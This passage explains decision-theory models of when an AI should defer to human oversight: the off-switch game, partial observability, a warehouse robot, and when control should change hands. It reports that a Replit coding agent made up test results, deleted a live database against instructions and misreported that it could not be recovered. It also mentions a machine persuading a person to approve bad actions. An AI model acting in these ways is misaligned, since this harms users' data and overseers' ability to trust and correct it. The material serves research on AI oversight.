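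Deferring loses value when the machine is more accurate. In the opening example of 1,000 questions, the machine was wrong in 6% of cases and the person in 10%. Suppose the same rates apply to proposed actions, and the machine and the person make mistakes independently. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, acting is worth 8.8 on average and deferring 8.4. Over 1,000 decisions, deferring every time would lose the value of 40 good actions.

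This changes quickly if a bad action does more harm than a good one does good.

| Loss from a bad action | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| 20 | 8.20 | 8.34 |
| 50 | 6.40 | 8.16 |
| 100 | 3.40 | 7.86 |

Deferring is better once the loss from a harmful action is more than about 17, even though the person is wrong more often than the machine. If the machine acts alone, 6% of its actions are harmful. If it defers, a harmful action goes ahead only when both are wrong, which happens 0.6% of the time. The person also blocks some good actions, but the loss from blocking one is only 10.

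Deferring helps less if the machine and the person tend to make the same mistakes. If they share 20 errors per 1,000 cases, as in the original example, deferring is better only when a bad action loses more than 20. If the machine can talk the person into approving all its bad actions, deferring prevents no harm, however high the stakes.

Unequal stakes can also favour letting the machine act. If a good action gains 50 and a bad one loses 10, acting is worth 46.4 and deferring 42.2. Stopping is worth 0 in the game because it leaves things as they are, but in an emergency doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice, so an automatic brake should not wait for the driver's permission.

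The choice also depends on whether people can correct a mistake later. Suppose again that a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, but a person who wrongly refuses can later change their mind and recover half the value. Deferring is then worth 8.87, slightly more than the 8.80 from acting. Many refusals can be reversed in this way. A programmer who wrongly stops an agent from deleting some files can delete them tomorrow, but may not be able to restore files that the agent was wrong to delete. If people could also undo half the harm from a bad action, acting would be better again, at 9.10 against 8.90. The case for deference is strongest when a refusal is easy to reverse and the action isn't.

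### Facts that only one side has

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that a machine may do better by not always deferring, even to someone who never reasons badly. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

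| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which gives an average of 1. They can average 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking, since the worst result is a loss of 1, and asks only about new-version code, which could crash the computer.

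This example supports letting a machine act on private information, but only if it can't share that information. If the assistant told the person which code it had and then deferred, the person would run the code only when it matched the system, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can make all the decisions with no loss. So can a side that already knows everything the other knows. Partial communication has less predictable effects, and sometimes makes it best for the machine to defer less often.

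Asking can be a way of sharing information. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf will collapse if it grabs an item. The supervisor can't see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Weighing a gain of 430 against a loss of 840, she expects the grab to be worth 49, so she would approve it. In the model, the robot can only act or ask. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot grabs the item and the shelf collapses.

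If the supervisor knows that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, she can tell from the question alone that she should stop the robot. Asking is then worthwhile as long as the robot puts the chance that she would regard the collapse as that bad above about 12% (100/840). If the robot also asked about every safe grab, it would lose this advantage, much as medical alerts lose their value when nearly all of them are irrelevant and doctors stop reading them.

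### When control should change hands

A machine's chance of being wrong can also change while it works. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit that had already made up data and test results deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the database. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a reason to treat an agent's earlier errors as a warning.

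Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help predict later ones in two sets of records. One set contained coding sessions, including 78 that they set aside for testing. The other contained 9,017 decisions by agents on multi-step tasks, including 270 failures. In both, a model that included earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional.

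They then simulated a project that could switch between an autonomous AI and a slower, more expensive mode in which a person directed the work with the AI's help. A policy that learned when to switch did better than using either mode throughout. The simulation assumed that human checking makes further errors less likely, so it doesn't show how much real supervision would help.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) also lets control vary, since the agent chooses when to ask and the person chooses when to check. It proves that if the two sides' interests are linked closely enough, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the person. Carey's machine with the wrong sign would not meet that condition.

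An agent's average error rate can be a poor guide to whether it should defer at a particular moment. Suppose an agent is normally wrong 6% of the time but 30% of the time just after a mistake, while the person supervising it has a constant error rate of 10%. If their mistakes would be equally harmful, the agent should normally go ahead, but after a mistake it should let the person decide until its own error rate falls below 10% again.
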